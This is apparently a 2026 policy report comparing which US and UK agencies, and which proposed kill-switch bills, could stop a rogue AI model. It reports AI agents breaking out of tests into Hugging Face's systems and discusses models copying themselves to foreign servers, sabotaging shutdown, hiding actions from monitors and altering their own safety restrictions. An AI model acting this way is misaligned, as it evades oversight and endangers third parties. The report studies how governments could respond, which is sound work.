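The NSA is part of the Defense Department, and its director, General Joshua Rudd, also leads Cyber Command. This could save time, because the people who find a copy of the AI on a foreign server and the people who can disable it answer to the same commander. Their powers differ, though. The NSA collects intelligence and protects sensitive systems, while Cyber Command carries out attacks.

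The NSA monitors foreign communications, so it might discover copies of the AI that no American company could see. It might also learn that a foreign government had found a copy and was keeping it secret. But the NSA mostly targets people and governments of interest to US officials, so it might not notice an AI that rented servers under an ordinary business name until someone supplied an account or address to look for.

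The agency has some expertise in AI models. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* describes a joint task force working out how to run commercial models safely on the most classified systems. A Cyber Command officer leads it, and most of the technical knowledge comes from the NSA's AI Security Center. Staff who do this work will learn how such models behave and what access they need, but not necessarily how to recognise an escaped copy on somebody else's machine.

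The NSA's director can also order some systems disconnected. The White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026), a memorandum of 12 June, lets the director send emergency directives to the heads of federal agencies. These directives cover only national security systems, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) defines as those that handle classified information or support military and intelligence missions. Such systems can include ones that a contractor runs for an agency. If a model went rogue on a classified cloud, the director could tell the agency concerned to have it shut off, but could not do the same for an identical copy in the company's ordinary data centre.

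Domestic surveillance law limits the NSA further. The government generally needs an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to target somebody inside the United States, and has to show that the target is probably a foreign power or its agent. An American company's runaway model would be unlikely to qualify. The NSA may lend experts to the FBI if the NSA's general counsel approves, so they could still help with domestic cases under the FBI's warrants.

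### One rogue AI in three countries

Suppose copies of an American company's model are running on rented servers in Virginia, Japan and Russia, with no government behind them. The table shows what each body could probably do, and with whose approval.

| Body | Virginia | Japan | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC3 | Examine seized machines and trace payments, when the FBI or a military investigator asks | Do the same for American or Japanese investigators, with Japan's consent | Analyse data that other agencies obtain |
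| Cyber Command | Lend experts, when a civilian agency asks and the Defense Department agrees | Help search networks with Japan's consent; act without it only on the authority of the president or, if delegated, the secretary | Break in and disable the copies, on the same authority |
| NSA | Lend experts with its general counsel's approval; order federal agencies to disconnect classified systems | Share intelligence through existing arrangements with Japan | Collect intelligence under its standing powers |

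**Virginia.** The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally bars the federal armed forces from enforcing civilian law unless the Constitution or Congress allows it. No court has decided whether disabling an AI on a private server would count as enforcing the law, particularly if nobody had committed a crime. Military lawyers would probably be cautious, and the military would rarely need to take the legal risk, because the cloud provider can close the account far more quickly and precisely than a military hacker could break in.

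State governors have more freedom because the act does not apply to National Guard troops under state command. In July 2025, Minnesota's governor activated the Guard's cyber specialists after an attack on the city of Saint Paul. These teams could help a hospital or a city clear a rogue AI from its computers. They would be less useful against copies in a commercial cloud, where the provider's engineers know the machines better.

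**Japan.** Cyber Command already sends teams to search partner countries' networks for intruders, if the host country consents. It calls these hunt forward operations. In 2021 Congress told the Defense Department to write a framework for them, covering the agreements needed before a team deploys and the role of US embassies. For a rogue AI, the US and Japan would want to settle those terms in advance, since negotiating them could easily take longer than the shutdown.

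The United States could also act without asking the host country. In 2016, before a cyber campaign against Islamic State propaganda, American officials argued over whether to warn the countries, including allies, that hosted some of the servers. With an ally like Japan, the United States would gain very little from secrecy, because the Japanese authorities could contact the provider themselves. They would also be much less likely to help with the next copy if they discovered that American hackers had broken into the provider's systems.

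The military has the clearest advantage over civilian agencies when the rogue AI is running in Russia, where a provider may ignore an American request. The 2018 provision on Russian cyberattacks would not apply, because Russia would not be attacking anyone, so the president would have to rely on broader powers. If Russian officials caught Americans hacking a data centre, they might not believe that the only target was a rogue AI.

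The operation might also be slow, depending on where the AI goes. Getting into a well-defended foreign network can take months of preparation. If the NSA already had access to the provider hosting the copies, Cyber Command might disable them within hours. Otherwise the military would have approval to act but no way in, while the copies moved elsewhere.

Civilian agencies are also gaining the means to act abroad. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), which Trump signed on 12 August, sets up a programme in which vetted American companies carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups for the government. One official from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security run the programme and must approve every operation in writing. They may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously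 injure anyone, or that would amount to a use of force under international law. A company must stop if it finds it has entered a computer in the United States.

The programme's targets have to be foreign groups, so it would not cover a rogue AI with no people behind it. It could cover a foreign gang that had launched an AI and lost control of it. The programme only began in August, so nobody knows how fast its approvals will be. But the programme weakens the argument that the military should lead because only the military can break into computers abroad.

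### Attacking a data centre

The military would have almost no reason to bomb a data centre in the United States, though people who favour a military agency sometimes have conventional strikes in mind. With the owner's consent or a warrant, federal agents could enter the building and have the power cut. A bomb would endanger the staff and destroy other customers' data, along with evidence of where the AI had sent its copies.

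The UN Charter forbids the US from using force on another state's territory unless it is defending itself against an armed attack or the Security Council has authorised the action. The other state could also consent, but a government willing to do that could switch off the servers itself. An AI that was only renting servers and copying itself would not have carried out an armed attack. The case for self-defence would be stronger if the AI were crippling hospitals or causing aircraft to crash, although the country where it was running might have done nothing wrong.

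The United States has long claimed a right to strike armed groups in countries that are "unwilling or unable" to stop them, and it used this claim to justify its 2014 attacks on Islamic State in Syria. Many governments have not accepted the doctrine, and nobody has applied it to an AI. Even under the US view, officials would normally have to ask the host government to act first, unless asking would clearly be useless or there was no time. They would also have to weigh the harm to civilians who depended on the same data centre.

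In practice the president would have to decide whether to order a strike. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, so Congress might hear about the strike only afterwards. A strike on a target in Russia or China could start a war between nuclear powers.

It would also achieve little if the AI had copies elsewhere, and would be unnecessary if somebody could cut the building's electricity or network cables by other means. A cyberattack on the building's power supply might do the same job with less destruction, but the host government could still regard it as an armed attack if it killed people.

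### Would the military be a good leader?

The military has people on duty at all hours, which most civilian agencies in this field would struggle to match. In August 2026 the head of Air Forces Cyber, Lieutenant General Thomas Hensley, set out a defence strategy that includes round-the-clock monitoring, according to ExecutiveGov's *Air Force Cyber Reveals Plan to Fight Hastening Cyberattacks*. Watch officers could take a call about a rogue AI at any hour, but they would not see one spreading through a commercial cloud, because the monitoring covers military networks.

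The military also has money. A law of July 2025 provided $1 billion over four years for offensive cyber operations, mostly for the command responsible for Asia and the Pacific, according to IBTimes UK's *'Hack Back:' New US Cyber Strategy Tells Private Firms to Respond Aggressively*. *Trump's Cyber Strategy* (Fattahi, 2026) contrasts the administration's turn towards offensive operations with its deep cuts at CISA. If an AI escaped tomorrow, the armed forces might have more trained people to spare than any civilian agency. That is a good reason to include them in the plan but a weaker reason to put them in charge, since Congress could also pay for more civilian staff.

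They are also used to holding drills. A law of December 2024 requires the Defense Department to run regular tabletop exercises with its contractors until the end of 2030, and to consult the heads of Cyber Command and DC3 about them. The simulated attacks must reflect what current and potential adversaries can do. Planners could probably meet this requirement by simulating an escaped AI model that hacks as well as a foreign intelligence service, and AI companies with defence contracts could take part. This may be the easiest way to get the government to rehearse an AI shutdown, because the law already requires the exercises.

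Defence officials are at least thinking about the problem. ExecutiveGov's *Intelligence Community CIOs Warn Autonomous AI Agents Are Reshaping Cyber Threat Landscape* reports that the chief information officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency has pointed to recent incidents at three AI companies as a case study. His main concern was how autonomous agents might affect the intelligence agencies' own networks, which is a narrower problem than finding and stopping an AI at large.

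The most serious practical objection to military leadership is that the armed forces have little access to developers. Cyber Command has no general right to read an AI company's logs or enter its buildings. The department buys AI models from several companies, but that doesn't let it see what their unreleased research models are doing. In July, the evidence that identified the agents at Hugging Face was in two companies' private records, so Cyber Command would have had to ask for it.

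Secrecy would make cooperation harder. Most engineers at AI and cloud companies do not have security clearances, so military officers might be unable to tell them how they know that an account belongs to a rogue AI. The engineers would then have to cut off a customer without seeing the evidence. Even the August programme for private companies has a classified annex, according to Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026). Officials could reduce the problem by clearing a few people at each major company beforehand and preparing a short statement they could share with everyone else.

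Putting the military in charge could also make an incident look more hostile than it is. Foreign police who would help the FBI might hesitate to give customer records to a command that attacks other countries' networks. A government that saw Cyber Command mobilising might suspect that the rogue AI was a cover story. Americans would reasonably worry about giving the armed forces a standing role in private data centres, especially if a false alarm could bring them in.

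The military therefore seems best suited to the narrower task of disabling copies of the AI in places where no provider or government will cooperate. Cyber Command would need to know in advance what evidence it needs before it can act, such as the location of the servers and the reasons for thinking that no foreign government is behind the AI. Most of that evidence would have to come from the developer, the cloud companies and the FBI. Cyber Command could agree with them now on a list of what is needed, and run an exercise to test how long they take to put it together.

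## Which shutdown powers have been proposed in the United States?

Members of Congress have introduced several bills to create the general shutdown power that US agencies lack, but they disagree about who should hold it. One bill would give it to the Department of Homeland Security. Others would give it to the Department of Commerce, a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, or the AI companies. California is considering a similar power for the state. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

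The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 23 July. In this debate, a "kill switch" is any dependable way of stopping an AI system, and seldom a physical button. Lieu's website carries a draft of the bill dated 13 July. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just before Hugging Face breach, AI kill switch bill was introduced* (2026) notes that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion three days later, so the draft was not a response to it. PRIA's *AI Kill Switch Act*, a summary of the introduced bill, gives the same thresholds, deadlines and penalties as the draft.

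The bill would add a section to the part of the Homeland Security Act that governs CISA. The homeland security secretary would hold the new powers and exercise them through CISA's director. CISA, which can currently only advise companies, would be able to give them orders.

### Which companies and models the bill covers

An AI system falls under the bill if the computing power used to develop it would have cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The bill treats a developer that owns its chips as if it had rented them. If renting one AI chip cost $2 an hour, for example, $100 million would buy 50 million chip-hours, or about seven months' use of 10,000 chips. If cloud prices halved, a developer could use twice as much computing power before the bill applied.

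A company is covered only if it operates such a system, offers it to outside users, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A bank with billions in revenue would not be covered just because its staff use a chatbot.

The revenue condition could temporarily exempt new models. If each model counts as a separate technology, the bill could not apply to a model released in June 2026 before 2027, because that model had no revenue in 2025. CISA could avoid this by treating a company's successive models as one technology, which is probably closer to what the sponsors want.

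The secretary would have to update the definitions of covered companies and covered systems within 90 days of enactment, and then every year. The factors to consider include the burden on small businesses, how developers release their models' weights, and whether the models could help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. These updates would probably let the department lower the thresholds or cover unreleased models later. Anyone who offers AI only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would stay exempt.

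The bill would not cover a cloud provider merely because a rogue AI had rented its servers. Some providers also sell access to AI models and might be covered for those, but an order goes to the company whose own system is involved in the incident. The bill therefore works best while the AI is still on its developer's machines. Once copies are running elsewhere, the bill mostly does not cover the companies best placed to stop them.

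### What counts as an incident

The secretary could issue an order after any of four kinds of "covered incident":

- somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- the system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
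- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second kind requires harm, so the secretary could act against an AI that was copying itself but had not yet harmed anyone or anything. But the fourth kind is very broad. The bill's examples include a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights without permission, and the system need not be hard to stop. A coding agent that switched off a safety check to finish a task sooner might count, even if its user stopped it a minute later. Companies could end up reporting many minor events, although any order would have to be proportionate to the incident.

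None of the four counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as adversarial testing in a controlled environment that simulates real conditions, but it does not define "other structured testing".

### The order and how CISA would check it

Before issuing an order, the secretary would have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, but would not need their agreement. The order could require the company to stop running the model, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts or shut the system down entirely. Companies would have to maintain the technical ability to do all of these.

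*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), an announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes a graduated framework that runs from a slowdown to a full shutdown. The draft bill is weaker, because it only obliges the secretary to consider requiring such a framework. Its milder measures include slowing the model down, disabling a single capability, and moving services that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version. The secretary would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. For example, a hospital that relied on the model would much prefer a switch to last year's version over a sudden outage.

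An order could be issued only after an incident had occurred, even if earlier evidence showed that one was likely. This may matter less in practice than it seems, because hiding activity from a monitor counts as a covered incident, and an AI could do that well before it escapes.

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry, the automatic record of what the system has been doing. It would also have to notify operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. CISA would then have to verify this by audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or other forensic work.

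The duty to notify users could be dangerous, though, because a rogue AI might control some of the accounts that receive the notice or read it in somebody's email. The company might argue that an early warning was not practicable, but clearer wording would be safer.

The draft sets no deadline for the shutdown itself, so the secretary would presumably put one in each order. It also contains no expiry date for orders and no procedure for deciding when a model may restart. A company's model could therefore stay offline even after CISA agreed it was harmless, because nobody had formally allowed it to restart.

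The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the secretary did not decide within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days. The draft has no provision on whether the court could suspend the order during its review. Appeals courts can normally do this with agency orders, so a company might get its model back within days if the judges doubted the evidence.

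### Reports and penalties

A company would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. Other proposals allow 24 hours. Fifteen days is reasonable for a careful account of what went wrong, but much too long if the government is to help stop the AI. CISA might hear sooner from a victim or the FBI, and could then act before the developer reports. A short first notice within hours, followed by a full report two weeks later, would serve both purposes.

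The maximum penalty would be $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company that only just met the revenue condition would earn about $1.4 million a day from its AI, so each day of violating the emergency provisions would cost it up to about 15 days' revenue. A company with $50 billion a year in revenue would lose at most about 15 per cent of its daily revenue. The largest developers could therefore afford to disobey an order for a while if they thought it was mistaken.

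CISA would also have to give notice and offer a hearing before imposing either penalty. If a company refused to stop a spreading AI, the attorney general could act more quickly by asking a federal court to order compliance. The bill lets CISA demand documents and testimony, and investigate abroad where other laws permit, but it does not allow CISA's staff to enter the company's building and switch the system off.

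One exception looks like a drafting mistake. A violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, the exception would excuse a company whose kill switch failed in an emergency if it repaired the switch three weeks later. The exception was presumably meant for paperwork and minor faults.

The draft also doesn't protect companies from customer lawsuits after an ordered shutdown, and it provides no money for CISA. The agency, already short of staff, would have 90 days to write the rules and would then need inspectors ready to travel at short notice.

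### Would it have covered the Hugging Face intrusion?

Lieu's office claims that the bill addresses the problems behind the Hugging Face intrusion. On the draft's wording, this is doubtful for two reasons.

The bill applies to systems that a company offers to outside users. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* reports that OpenAI attributed the incident to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not released. The unreleased model would not meet this condition, but GPT-5.6 Sol might if OpenAI was already selling it. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) describes Sol as a pre-release model too. Even if Sol was on sale, a model that new would have had no revenue in 2025, so the bill would cover OpenAI only if CISA counted OpenAI's earlier models as the same technology.

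The other difficulty is the exclusion for testing. The agents were working on OpenAI's ExploitGym tasks, a clear case of structured testing, so OpenAI could argue that the whole episode took place during a test. CISA could reply that the test covered only what happened inside the sandbox. Hugging Face's live service was not a controlled environment, and nobody had agreed to a test there, so the break-in happened outside testing even though the agents' instructions came from the test.

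CISA's argument seems better to me as a matter of common sense, and it fits what the sponsors say they want.

But the words "other structured testing" do not require a controlled environment, and a court might apply them as written. The secretary could not fix this by rule, because the secretary can update only the definitions of companies and systems, not of incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) lists whether the bill covers such cases as an open question.

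If the bill had been law and had clearly applied, it would still have done little to stop the attack, because CISA would not have known which company to send an order to until the attack was over. Even if OpenAI had treated the storage-system breach of 5 July as a covered incident, its report would not have been due until 20 July, a week after the agents' last activity at Hugging Face.

CISA might have been more useful in the clean-up. An inspector required to verify the shutdown might have found the model version and stolen keys that OpenAI at first missed, though perhaps no faster than OpenAI's engineers did.

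The exclusion for testing matters beyond this case because Anthropic's three breaches and its agents' visa applications also began in tests. Congress could narrow the exclusion so that it ends as soon as a system reaches a computer or network outside the test. It could also extend the bill to models that a company uses only internally.

Lieu's office also cites the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June, when the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law". The bill might not have helped there either. Officials worried that people could get around the model's safeguards, but a model that obeys a malicious user has not necessarily pursued a goal of its own, concealed anything or resisted a shutdown. Without deaths or very large losses, the case would not have counted as a covered incident. If Congress wants one power for both rogue AI and dangerous misuse, it will have to add misuse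 to the list of covered incidents.

### Other places to put the power

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill, from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is mainly about audits and transparency. Its trigger is better than the AI Kill Switch Act's in one respect, because the secretary could act before anything had happened. The power is also aimed at development, where the summer's incidents began.

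The FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary for AI security, who could license independent organisations to assess companies' practices. The department would then have regular contact with developers and some knowledge of their systems before an emergency. CISA would have to build both from scratch. But the department has much less experience than CISA of helping the owners of hacked computers. Under the higher bar, a company and the department may also disagree about whether a risk is catastrophic or imminent.

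Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch. The company would decide when to use the switch. Kennedy tried to advance the bill on 16 September by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, but Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026).

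Kennedy's design gives the government no new power over companies, and the developer's engineers can act faster than an official in Washington. But the design would not help if a company was slow to notice a problem or reluctant to act. OpenAI's staff could have stopped their test after the June alert and chose not to. A second party with the power to overrule them might have helped, if it had known about the alert.

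Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas want to ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to enforce the ban. The department could order dangerous systems disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* in Tom's Guide. Developers of the most advanced models would need its permission to build and release them.

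*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's official summary, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. That is close to what most people call AGI, so the ban could apply sooner than its name suggests. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their development and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could lose the right to exist.

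This department would come closest to a single agency built for the job, with its own experts and knowledge of what happens inside the companies. It would also take the longest to set up. The bill would pause advanced AI development until the department was running and had clear rules, so the industry would have a strong reason to want it staffed quickly. One drawback is that the department would supervise the destruction of superintelligent systems, even though investigators would need the weights. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the company to preserve them.

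**The Department of Energy.** Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, have proposed an Energy Department programme to test advanced AI systems before release. Their bill, S. 2938, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to the summary on Congress Docket. If a chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second and cost $2 an hour, that much training would cost about $139 million. At those prices, the bill's threshold and Lieu's would cover similar models. The two would diverge as chips became cheaper, because only Lieu's depends on price.

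The bill's definition of an "adverse AI incident" includes loss of control, scheming and attempts at either. The programme could keep an untested model off the market, but it is designed to evaluate models, not to issue emergency orders. Its staff would be more useful as advisers, because they might already know how a model behaved when it tried to avoid oversight. The Energy Department also runs laboratories with experience handling dangerous technology in secret.

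**California.** On 18 November the state's Government Operations Agency published recommendations that would let California order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) also describes wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development, and a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Companies would need containment protocols, with independent checks that they work.

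The full report recommends that an order stay in force while a court reviews it. The state would have to use the least restrictive measure that dealt with the danger, and the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which was consulted on the report, would be responsible for following up. The office handles disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires, so it knows how to keep services going during a disruption, but it would have to get its knowledge of AI models from elsewhere.

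California has an unusual advantage because several of the leading developers have their headquarters there, so a state inspector could reach them within hours. Many of their data centres are in other states, where Californian officials have no authority over the buildings, but California could still order the companies to stop the machines remotely. The recommendations need legislation, and Gavin Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for them.

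A narrower federal proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would help people recognise a rogue AI but wouldn't give anyone power to stop it. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, announced the bill on 9 September. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines for tracking AI agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do. If most companies followed these guidelines, an agent with no identifiable builder would be easier to spot.

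| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Who carries it out | Review | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident outside testing | Homeland security secretary, through CISA | Developer | Secretary, then federal appeals court | In House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce secretary | Developer | Federal courts | In House committee; revision under discussion |
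| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer loses control of its AI | Developer | Developer | No government order to review | Blocked in the Senate on 16 September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence or certain dangerous capabilities | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Developer, under supervision | Federal courts | In committee |
| Energy Department programme | Planned release of an advanced model | Energy Department | Developer, by withholding the model | Federal courts | In committee |
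| California's recommendations | An emergency | State of California | Developer | Court, with the order in force meanwhile | No legislation passed |

In every row, the developer carries out the decision, which would not stop copies running on other people's computers. None of the six proposals centers on an order to the cloud providers, payment companies and network operators that would have to act against those copies. An agency with one of these powers would still need the FBI's warrants, or the voluntary help of many companies, to stop them.

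### Objections to a mandated kill switch

Paul objected mainly that Congress should understand the technology better before regulating it so broadly. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence. Kennedy answered that another study would only cause delay. He has also called his bill imperfect but necessary, according to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*.

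The thresholds in Lieu's bill largely resolve the prescription example, since hardly any medical software company would earn $500 million from a model that cost $100 million to train. But a doctor's prescription software might still stop working if it ran on another company's large model and CISA had that model shut down. The list of milder measures would help, but only if the secretary made companies adopt them.

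Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, is among those who doubt that a government kill switch would work in time. The procedure in the AI Kill Switch Act lends his view considerable support. The secretary has to learn of the incident, consult two other officials and identify the right company, which then has to find every running copy of the AI. A request for reconsideration does not suspend an order, which avoids one delay, but the bill's 15-day reporting period adds a much longer one.

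The sponsors' best reply is that a shutdown mechanism has to exist before anyone can use it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, one of the groups backing the bill, points out that no law now guarantees that developers can stop their most powerful systems. Requiring developers to build a shutdown mechanism could therefore be worthwhile even if CISA never issued an order in time, because the company could use it on its own initiative.

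Thierer and other critics also worry about misuse. A government could use a shutdown order to punish a company that had criticised it, or to favour a competitor. Lieu's bill offers some protection by requiring the secretary to find that an incident occurred, keep the response proportionate and report to Congress. But the bill defines loss of control so broadly that a hostile official could probably find a qualifying incident at any large developer. The official who issued the order would also decide the first appeal. A requirement to use the least restrictive measure, as in California's report, would give a court a more definite standard to enforce.

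Kennedy's bill largely avoids government misuse by leaving the switch with the company. But a hacker or disgruntled employee who got hold of it could still cut off a service that millions of people use, and a rogue AI might try to disable the switch. The AI Kill Switch Act treats interference with a shutdown as an incident but does not tell companies how to secure the mechanism. CISA's shutdown standards could cover this, but they would be voluntary, and CISA would have 180 days to publish them, twice the time allowed for the binding rules.

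Thierer also objects that a mandated switch would set a false baseline of safety. A company could truthfully say its model had a kill switch that met federal rules, and customers and officials might then worry less about dangers the switch could not stop. Lieu's bill is open to this objection because it requires CISA to verify a shutdown after ordering one but not to test the switch beforehand. California's proposal for verified protocols comes closer to solving the problem, especially if the checks include timed shutdowns of a real system, because a failed drill would at least show people how little protection they had.

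Supporters also deny that such rules would hold the industry back. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that developers who can reliably stop their agents will be able to use them in riskier settings and win more customers. This is plausible for ordinary failures in business use, where the customer sees the benefit. It is less clear that customers would pay for protection against a rare escape, since much of the damage would fall on people who aren't the developer's customers.

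### Will any of them pass?

Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress on 3 January 2027. In August he argued that it needed to pass this year, according to his office, and on 9 November he told Bloomberg Government that Congress could pass it before the session ended. But the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Republicans control both chambers until January, and only two of the bill's 12 cosponsors as of 19 October, Moran and Anna Paulina Luna of Florida, were Republicans.

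If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends, it will lapse and Lieu will have to reintroduce it. He will be in a stronger position then, because House Democrats, who will have the majority in January, elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, on 18 November. He is also drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

The FRONTIER Act is in a similar position. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and perhaps a vote on a combined package in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The main dispute is about state law. The introduced version would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as incident reporting, but under a summary Trahan released on 19 November, states could keep stricter rules. Lieu has said he would reject a federal law that limited how strict states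 could be. The outcome could decide how much of California's plan survives, because a shutdown power is of little use to the state if companies don't have to report incidents to it.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported in September that senators from both parties expected no progress on the Kennedy, Sanders or Hawley bills. AP reported on 4 December, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), that a kill switch was still among the leading ideas but that lawmakers had not agreed on what a final law should contain.

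The new Congress may be friendlier to such proposals, but President Trump could still veto its bills, and in September he called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, give the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. They would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes openings for bipartisan legislation but calls its scope and timing uncertain.

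Public opinion is on the sponsors' side. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. The AI Policy Institute, which ran the poll, campaigns for stricter AI policy, and few people would tell a pollster that they opposed such a capability, so the result is weak evidence of support for any particular agency.

The choice of agency may depend as much on Congress's committees as on the agencies' abilities. Lieu's bill amends the Homeland Security Act, so it went to the Homeland Security Committee, while the FRONTIER Act went to Energy and Commerce. Committee leaders usually prefer to give new powers to departments they oversee. Some Democrats have suggested a select panel on AI, which could compare the candidate agencies. But Lau and colleagues note that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions.

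## Could the UK AI Security Institute take the job?

The UK AI Security Institute probably knows more about dangerous AI behaviour than any other British public body, but it cannot order anyone to switch a system off. Police, intelligence officers and the armed forces have most of the practical means of stopping a rogue AI. A Bill that was close to completing its passage through Parliament in early December 2026 would let a minister give orders to data centres. The government does not appear to have named any of these bodies to lead.

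### A research organisation in the Cabinet Office

The institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until Andy Burnham broke up that department soon after he became prime minister in July 2026. Responsibility for the institute went to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the other departments, according to the government fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*. This could help in an emergency, because the Cabinet Office also runs the committee that handles national crises.

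Before the move, the AI Security Institute said it had a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart, CAISI, gets about an eighth as much money, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the government promised the institute another £120 million in October. That is nearly two years of its earlier budget. The institute also has priority access to publicly funded supercomputers. It could use them to run its own model for analysing evidence, something Hugging Face's staff had to arrange during an attack.

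Developers let the institute test leading models before release, and some give it privileged access to their development methods. Its researchers study whether AI systems can copy themselves, manipulate people or evade attempts to control them. They also measure how well models hack. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the institute had estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut that estimate to under five months.

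This knowledge would be most useful in the first hours of an incident. Staff who had already tested the escaped model could tell officials roughly which computers it could break into, and might recognise its behaviour in a cloud provider's logs. They could help much less with regaining control. In a letter to Burnham at the end of November, the institute's directors wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations", as The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported. The directors saw no reliable evidence that those techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

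### What the institute lacks

Ministers created the institute by administrative decision rather than by Act of Parliament, so they can move or close it without a vote. Lord Tarassenko, an engineer who sits in the House of Lords, proposed three amendments on giving it statutory powers, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. None appears to have succeeded.

Because the institute has no legal right to see a model, its access depends on the developers' consent. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported that by October 2026 the institute had "once again" been given access to major US models before release, so it must have been without that access for a time. An emergency agency in that position could face an escaped model that its staff had never seen. As in the United States, testing before release also misses models that a developer uses only internally.

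The institute cannot order a shutdown or enter a company's premises either. On 30 November, Burnham warned Parliament that AI was approaching a tipping point where it might improve itself without human direction. Yet he only asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

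The institute has no operational force. Its technical staff are researchers, and it is not known to run an emergency desk at night or to employ investigators who can seize a computer. But in October the government announced that the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre were considering how to respond to incidents involving autonomous AI agents, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). The two would make a sensible pair, since the institute understands the models and the centre deals with cyberattacks every day.

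### The bodies that already respond to cyberattacks

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. It helps organisations respond to serious cyberattacks, and handled 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2025. Its staff advise the victim, share intelligence and bring in approved security companies, but the victim decides what to do. The NCSC resembles CISA in the United States in this respect, but has the advantage of belonging to an intelligence agency.

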